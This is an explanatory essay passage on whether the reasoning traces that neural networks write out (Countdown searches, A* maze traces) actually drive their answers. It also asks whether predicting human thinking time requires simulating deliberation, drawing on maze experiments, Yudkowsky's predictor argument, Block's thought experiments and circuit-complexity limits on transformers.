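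The researchers trained a network on 500,000 traces generated by 12 simple search programs, and only 57% of the traces reached the target. They trained another network of the same size on 500,000 correct solutions with no searching. The network trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, and the other solved 25.73%. Further training that rewarded correct answers added about 5 or 6 percentage points to the search-trained network's score. The improved networks also solved about 4% of a set of hard puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve. Before this further training, the search-trained network did not closely follow any one program. The program it most resembled visited many of the same combinations of numbers, with an overlap score of 0.57 out of 1.

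These large gains have at least two possible explanations. The network may use each written step to work out the next, as A\* does, or it may benefit only from the extra forward passes that a longer text allows. In Countdown, a network that writes out a search also gets more attempts, because it can try dozens of additions and subtractions and stop when it reaches the target, while a network that writes only a solution has to commit to its first one.

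### Traces from the wrong maze

If the steps themselves help, training on the wrong steps should remove the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with 30-by-30 mazes. They trained networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct path. Some networks also received the correct A\* trace for each maze, while others received a trace from a maze with a different start, goal and walls. The table shows the share of new mazes in which each network's path reached the goal without crossing a wall. For the mazes with random walls, the researchers did not report a network trained only on solutions.

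| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Mismatched traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Mismatched traces worked about as well as correct ones for networks trained on mazes without loops, and much better than correct ones for networks trained on mazes with random walls. Networks trained on mismatched traces learned to produce traces that made no sense for the maze they were given. Most of these traces began by examining a square that wasn't the start or went through a wall, and a program that checked them against A\*'s rules rejected every one.

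This is strong evidence that a network can benefit from writing a trace without writing a valid one. A trace from another maze doesn't show where the walls of the real maze are. But each forward pass also takes in the description of the real maze, so the network could work on the real path in its activations while it writes about another maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the written text acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person could understand it. Training another network on filler text of the same length would help show how much of the benefit comes from the extra forward passes alone.

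Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either one alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when some of the traces came from the wrong maze and rose again when all of them did. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This makes sense, because a network trained on both kinds can neither rely on the written steps nor safely ignore them.

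The results were different for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained further on 50,000 mazes. On mazes with long corridors, it found a path 78.2% of the time after training on solutions alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with mismatched ones. Mismatched traces were no better than solutions alone on four of the five kinds of maze. The researchers regard these results as largely consistent with their main experiment, because training on mismatched traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved about 1% of the corridor mazes. But training on solutions alone helped just as much, so the mismatched traces apparently added nothing. Although the researchers point out that the model may have been trained on similar mazes before, this is a clear case in which only correct traces helped.

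### Valid steps and correct answers

Valmeekam and colleagues also checked how often a correct path followed a valid trace. For the network trained on correct traces from mazes without loops, 97.7% of correct paths on mazes of the same kind followed a valid trace. A network trained on fewer examples did worse on both accuracy and trace validity when tested on mazes with longer A\* traces than any in training. At the greatest length tested, it solved only 16.2% of the mazes, and only 51.8% of its correct paths followed a valid trace.

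The researchers conclude that a trace's validity doesn't reliably predict whether the path is correct, because if it did, every correct path would follow a valid trace. That is a demanding standard, and their error counts for the first network still imply a clear connection. Combined over all five kinds of test maze, more than 95% of its valid traces ended in a correct path, compared with fewer than 5% of its invalid ones. Part of this difference is built in, because the checking program rejects a trace that doesn't lead to the final path. The difference could also arise because hard mazes cause errors in both the trace and the path.

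Networks trained on mismatched traces can still give correct answers, which shows that valid steps are not necessary for a correct answer. It does not show that a network trained on correct traces ignores them. The two networks may find paths in different ways, just as repeated addition and long multiplication reach the same product by different steps.

Training can also weaken the connection. After training networks on correct traces, Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded them only for correct paths, much as developers reward reasoning models for correct answers. On mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the network trained on mazes without loops, however, validity on mazes of that kind stayed at about 97% to 98% while accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%. Rewarding only the answer therefore doesn't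 always make the steps less valid, but it does nothing to prevent this. Trace length was no more reliable a guide, since it tracked the length of A\*'s search on familiar mazes but not on unfamiliar ones.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the same research group argues more generally against treating what a reasoning model writes as a record of its thinking. The paper discusses a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues that reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that reasoning models shift between voices and perspectives as they write, and suggested that these shifts explain why the models do well. But a model could learn to write in several voices from its training text without relying on them for the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of question answering by their own group, which had results similar to those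 for mazes. They claim only that written steps need not be meaningful.

*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between these views. A language model's forward passes are separate, and the written tokens carry the state of the computation from one to the next. This makes them part of the computation, but their role in it may differ from what they mean in English. For example, the word "therefore" in a chain of thought need not mark an inference, and a number may affect the computation even if the sentence around it doesn't.

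### Changing a step

Researchers can find out which parts of the text matter by changing them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) examines language models that write out multi-step calculations such as long multiplication. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the written steps had little effect on accuracy. The researchers then replaced entire numbers with single tokens that a person couldn't read. Models trained on these tokens did slightly better than before at multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another task in which the tokens had to stand for larger numbers. In these tasks, the intermediate results seem to matter, but not the words around them or the usual way of writing the digits.

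A more direct test is to edit one step and let the model continue. In the Countdown example, the network writes that 74 − 44 = 30 and later uses the 30 to reach 18. Suppose researchers changed the 30 to 31 everywhere it appears. If the network then used the written number, it would subtract 12 from 31 and get 19, so it would have to keep searching. If it wrote that it had reached 18 anyway, it must have got the answer from somewhere else, perhaps from the original numbers.

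Either result needs a control. A network might recalculate 74 − 44 and correct the result to 30, which would show that it was checking its steps rather than ignoring them. It might also fail only because it had never seen such an error in training. Researchers should therefore also edit a number in a dead end that the solution doesn't use. If both edits disrupted the answer equally, the network would probably be reacting to the unusual text. If only the first edit disrupted it, and in the way the arithmetic predicts, that would be good evidence that the answer depends on the number.

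*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) uses similar edits, but to produce better training examples. It inserts a correct step into a failed Countdown search, removes what came after that point, and has the network continue from there. The same procedure with a wrong step would make a useful test.

Sometimes researchers don't need to edit the steps, because the model makes mistakes of its own. Gandhi and colleagues' network made about two arithmetic errors per search. Researchers could check whether the next steps used the wrong results, as a person who forgot a carry would. In about 8% of its responses, the maze network trained on correct traces from mazes without loops wrote a trace that obeyed A\*'s rules, then gave as its answer a different path from the one the trace led to.

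A network trained on think-aloud records would need the same tests. It might learn to produce what people say at each point in a puzzle, including their mistakes, without using any of it to find the digits. Researchers could give such a network a record of the letter puzzle ending with its own statement that L is 3. If L were 3, column 2 would carry nothing into column 3, so E would have to be even. If the network next output that E is even, it would be using the mistaken value. If it gave E as 9 and reached the right answer without ever correcting L, its statement about L would match Subject 3's but play no part in its solution.

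## Whether predicting thinking time requires representing thought

Researchers can edit the steps that a network writes out, but a time head outputs only a predicted response time. It makes this prediction in one forward pass, even when a person would think for several minutes. Still, there is a good argument that a very accurate time head would have to represent much of what the person would discover.

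How long people think depends on what they find. In the earlier example of two nearly identical chess positions, capturing a pawn is safe in one and loses to a rook sacrifice in the other. A network that correctly predicted thinking times in both positions would need information about whether the sacrifice works.

### Predictors and simulators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can choose the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97", but a model has to factor 8633 to predict what comes next. People may also spend hours on a text, while GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, have to predict each word in a fixed number of layers. To predict text that contains mistakes, a model also has to predict which mistakes the writer will make. Yudkowsky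 cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

Thinking times are also effects of a hidden process, so the argument applies to them too. But Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that predictors think like people. An actress who correctly guesses someone's mistakes and performs them doesn't have to be as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky would be surprised if GPTs made predictions by thinking the way people do, because prediction is a different and harder task. The argument therefore supports the view that a predictor must know what people would find, but not that it must use the same steps to find it.

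One commenter on the post objected to comparing the two tasks, because brains also predict what their senses will receive, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that the post was a response to people who think a model can't learn abilities beyond those of the people whose text it imitates. The commenter also noted that knowing what would reduce a model's error is very little help in predicting what the model will do. This second point matters more for thinking times, because training rewards a network for knowing whether the rook sacrifice works, but the network may never learn to work it out.

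A related view treats language models as simulators. In the post *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus applies the term to any model trained to predict its data, because such a model can continue a text by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post explains that the model learns how texts develop, much as the laws of physics describe how the world develops, and that calling it a simulator doesn't imply that it simulates people in detail.

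A language model could continue a chess player's spoken thoughts until the player chose a move, and researchers could estimate the thinking time from the length of the generated text. A time head outputs the thinking time without generating any of those thoughts, so the simulator view gives little reason to expect simulated deliberation inside it.

### Four things a predictor might need

Someone who says that a predictor must represent thought may mean that it must encode the problem's difficulty, the result of the person's deliberation, or the steps that led to that result. They may also mean that the predictor must itself deliberate towards a goal.

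Suppose half of a set of chess positions are easy, and players take 2 seconds on each. The other half look hard, and each offers a tempting capture. In half of these, the capture is good and players take 6 seconds. In the rest, the capture has a refutation, a reply that makes it a mistake. Only a search reveals the refutation, and players take 14 seconds. The average time over all the positions is 6 seconds, and the variance is

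½ × (2 − 6)² + ¼ × (6 − 6)² + ¼ × (14 − 6)² = 24.

A predictor that never searches can recognize which positions look hard. Its best predictions are 2 seconds for the easy positions and 10 for the hard ones. These predictions have a variance of 16, and the thinking times have a variance of 24, so the predictions explain two-thirds of the variance and have a correlation of √(16/24), or about 0.82, with the times. Allie's correlation was 0.697, which corresponds to about half the variance. A correlation of that size is therefore not enough to show that a network searches.

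To explain the remaining variance of 8, the predictor needs one more piece of information, whether the capture has a refutation.

| What the predictor might contain | In the example | Does a perfect prediction require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Whether the position looks hard | Yes |
| Result | Whether the capture has a refutation | Yes |
| Steps | Which replies the player examines, and in what order | No |
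| Deliberation towards a goal | A search for a good move in order to win | No |

Encoding the result is a weak requirement, because any perfect predictor meets it through its output alone. Such a predictor outputs 14 seconds only when there is a refutation, so anyone who knows how the example works can infer the refutation from the predicted time. A probe that detected the refutation in a network's last layer might therefore be reading only the predicted time. Finding the refutation in an earlier layer and showing that the predicted time depends on it would be more informative.

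Thinking time also depends on what the player finds, which may differ from the truth. If weak players overlook half of the refutations, they will take 6 seconds in those cases instead of 14. To predict each response time, a network would need to determine both whether a refutation exists and whether this player would see it.

The steps matter more if players examine several moves. Suppose a player spends 4 seconds on each candidate move and stops at the first good one. If the first two fail and the third works, the player takes 12 seconds. A perfect predictor must determine how many moves the player would reject, which depends on the order in which the player considers them. But it could evaluate all the moves at once and then count the bad ones before the first good one. It would predict the right time without going through the moves in order, just as Townsend's parallel search produced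 the same times as a serial one.

One comment on Yudkowsky's post suggests that the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more the predictor must resemble a simulation. This seems right for thinking time. A player's total thinking time reveals little about the order of their thoughts, but a network that also had to predict where the player looked during each second would need much more information about that order.

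The predictor in the example does not need to have the player's goal. The player wants to win, but training rewards the network only for predicting the time accurately. A network might still learn to search for strong moves because this helps it predict what strong players find.

### Prediction without deliberation

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses without thinking in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible conversation that can be typed in an hour and where everything one side says makes sense. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says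 it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. The machine is useful here even if that objection is right. A table like the machine's could list every chess position with the average time that players of each rating take on it. It would predict those averages perfectly without examining any moves.

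In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in the game against the other. He plays brilliantly without needing to understand the positions. His thinking times would be convincing too, because he has to wait for one grandmaster to move before he can reply to the other. In both examples, people's deliberation determines the output, but the system that produces it doesn't deliberate.

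A common reply is that such tables are far too large to learn. Even if no position had occurred twice, the nearly 11 million mobile phone games of four-in-a-row would have covered only about one in 30 million of the game's positions. A table would have no entry for the rest. A trained network can make useful predictions about positions nobody has played, so it must have learned something more compact than a table.

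But a compact rule doesn't have to be a search. Suppose the network in the invented example learns that captures tend to have refutations when the king is exposed, and that this cue is right 75% of the time. Its best predictions for hard-looking positions are 12 seconds when the cue is present and 8 when it isn't. This explains a quarter of the remaining variance and raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.87. A cue that was right 90% of the time would raise it to 0.94. A network could therefore become very accurate by combining such cues, and only positions where the cues are wrong would show that it wasn't searching.

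Some shortcuts always give the right answer. Suppose a person reads the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This takes eight steps. A network could instead work on all four pairs at once, combine the pairs into two groups of four, then combine the two groups. It would reach the same answer, "even", in three rounds. For 1,024 digits it would need ten rounds, and it would never pass through most of the person's intermediate states.

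This problem, called parity, also complicates the argument that learning favours compact procedures. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so looking at most of the digits doesn't help. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a favourable bound on learning parity for transformers that write out intermediate steps and finds a much less favourable one for those that don't. The advantage of working step by step therefore may not extend to a time head, which has nowhere to write the steps.

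### Noise in human times

A player may be distracted or tired, and the position doesn't show this. The table shows the highest correlation that each predictor could reach when random variation is added to the times in the invented example.

| Typical random variation (standard deviation) | Predictor that never searches | Predictor that also knows whether there is a refutation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.00 |
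| 2.8 seconds | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 seconds | 0.57 | 0.70 |

A correlation of about 0.70 could therefore come from a predictor that never searches, if people's times are fairly consistent, or from one that captures everything about thinking time that can be predicted from the position, if they vary more. We can't tell which without an estimate of the noise.

Knowing the result still improves the predictions when the times are noisy. With a standard deviation of 5 seconds, knowing the result reduces the average squared error from 33 to 25, the same reduction of 8 as without noise. But the network would need more examples to learn this. Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging when they test the network. If 25 players faced each position, the two predictors' correlations with the average times would be 0.80 and 0.98.

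### What one forward pass can compute

If a person's deliberation has more consecutive steps than a network has layers, the network can't go through them one after another in a single pass. Whether the network could reach the same result another way is a question for complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve any problem that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in one pass. Each gate in such a circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, but the number of layers stays the same. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. Transformers are limited in this way because they process all their tokens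 in parallel, which makes them efficient to train but allows few consecutive steps.

TC⁰ lies within P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of *n*. Researchers generally believe that P is larger. If so, one pass can't always determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". A person can apply one rule after another until the conclusion appears or no rule adds anything. When the chain of rules is long, there may be no way to find the answer without working through the steps.

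The theorem assumes that the number of bits in each activation grows only with the logarithm of *n*, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice. The other conditions matter more. The limit concerns exact answers, applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no strong limits are known even for threshold circuits with only a few layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) still lists the question as open. AI systems have since settled several famous problems in complexity theory. In November, Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) discussed a proof that VP ≠ VNP (an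 algebraic relative of P ≠ NP) and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but neither result separates TC⁰ from P.

Part of the limit on transformers holds even if TC⁰ equals P. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) restates a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that an ordinary computer can reproduce *r* written steps of a transformer in roughly *r*² + *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. For a single pass, this is about *n*². The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, proves that some problems can be solved in *n*³ steps but not in *n*², so no transformer of fixed size can solve those problems in one pass. No one has proved that one pass must fail on problems that are quick to solve one step at a time, such as following chains of rules.

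### What written steps add

Written steps relax the limit because each new pass can use the results of earlier ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, a transformer with the usual precision still can't go beyond TC⁰. If the number can grow as any power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The second result assumes a simplified form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

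Le and colleagues proved that transformers keep gaining the ability to solve new problems as they are allowed more written steps. For example, they can solve some problems with about *n*^1.01 steps that they can't solve with about *n*. The proof uses the fact that a transformer can reproduce *t* steps of an ordinary computer in about *t* written steps, and a computer can reproduce *t* written steps in at most about *t*³ steps of its own. Since computers can solve more problems in *t*⁹ steps than in *t*³, transformers can solve more with *t*⁹ written steps than with *t*. Le and colleagues then narrowed this gap by padding the inputs with extra symbols, which makes them longer without making the problems harder.

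These results show what some transformer could do with suitable weights, but they don't show what training would produce. They also concern the number of written steps a transformer needs, which may differ from the number of steps a person takes.

### From solving a problem to predicting its time

The limits on what a network can solve in a single pass also apply to predicting response times exactly. For any yes-or-no problem that one pass can't solve, there could be a person who always solves it in 60 seconds but pauses for one more second when the answer is yes. Predicting this person's time correctly in every case would reveal the answer, so no single pass could do it. But a network could predict 60.5 seconds every time, without any information about the answer, and always be within half a second.

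A one-pass predictor therefore can't replay arbitrarily long deliberation, but it can often estimate how long the deliberation will take. Predicting an hour requires no more layers than predicting 2 seconds. The estimate will be good if visible features, such as the number of rules or the size of a maze, largely determine the time. It may be poor if only a search would reveal whether the person finds the answer at the first step or the thousandth.

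Ordinary chess is always played on 64 squares, so it has finitely many positions, and a large enough network could in principle store them all. Theorems about sufficiently long inputs therefore don't limit what a network can do in ordinary chess. We can't use them to determine whether Allie's time head uses information about future moves. Leela's network does use such information to choose its moves, although the information seems to extend only about seven moves ahead.

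A model that writes out a search before predicting a person's response time can spread the computation over many passes. It could work through the position, find the refutation and then predict 14 seconds. Researchers would still have to test whether the prediction depended on that search, because the maze networks often found correct paths after writing traces that made no sense for the maze.
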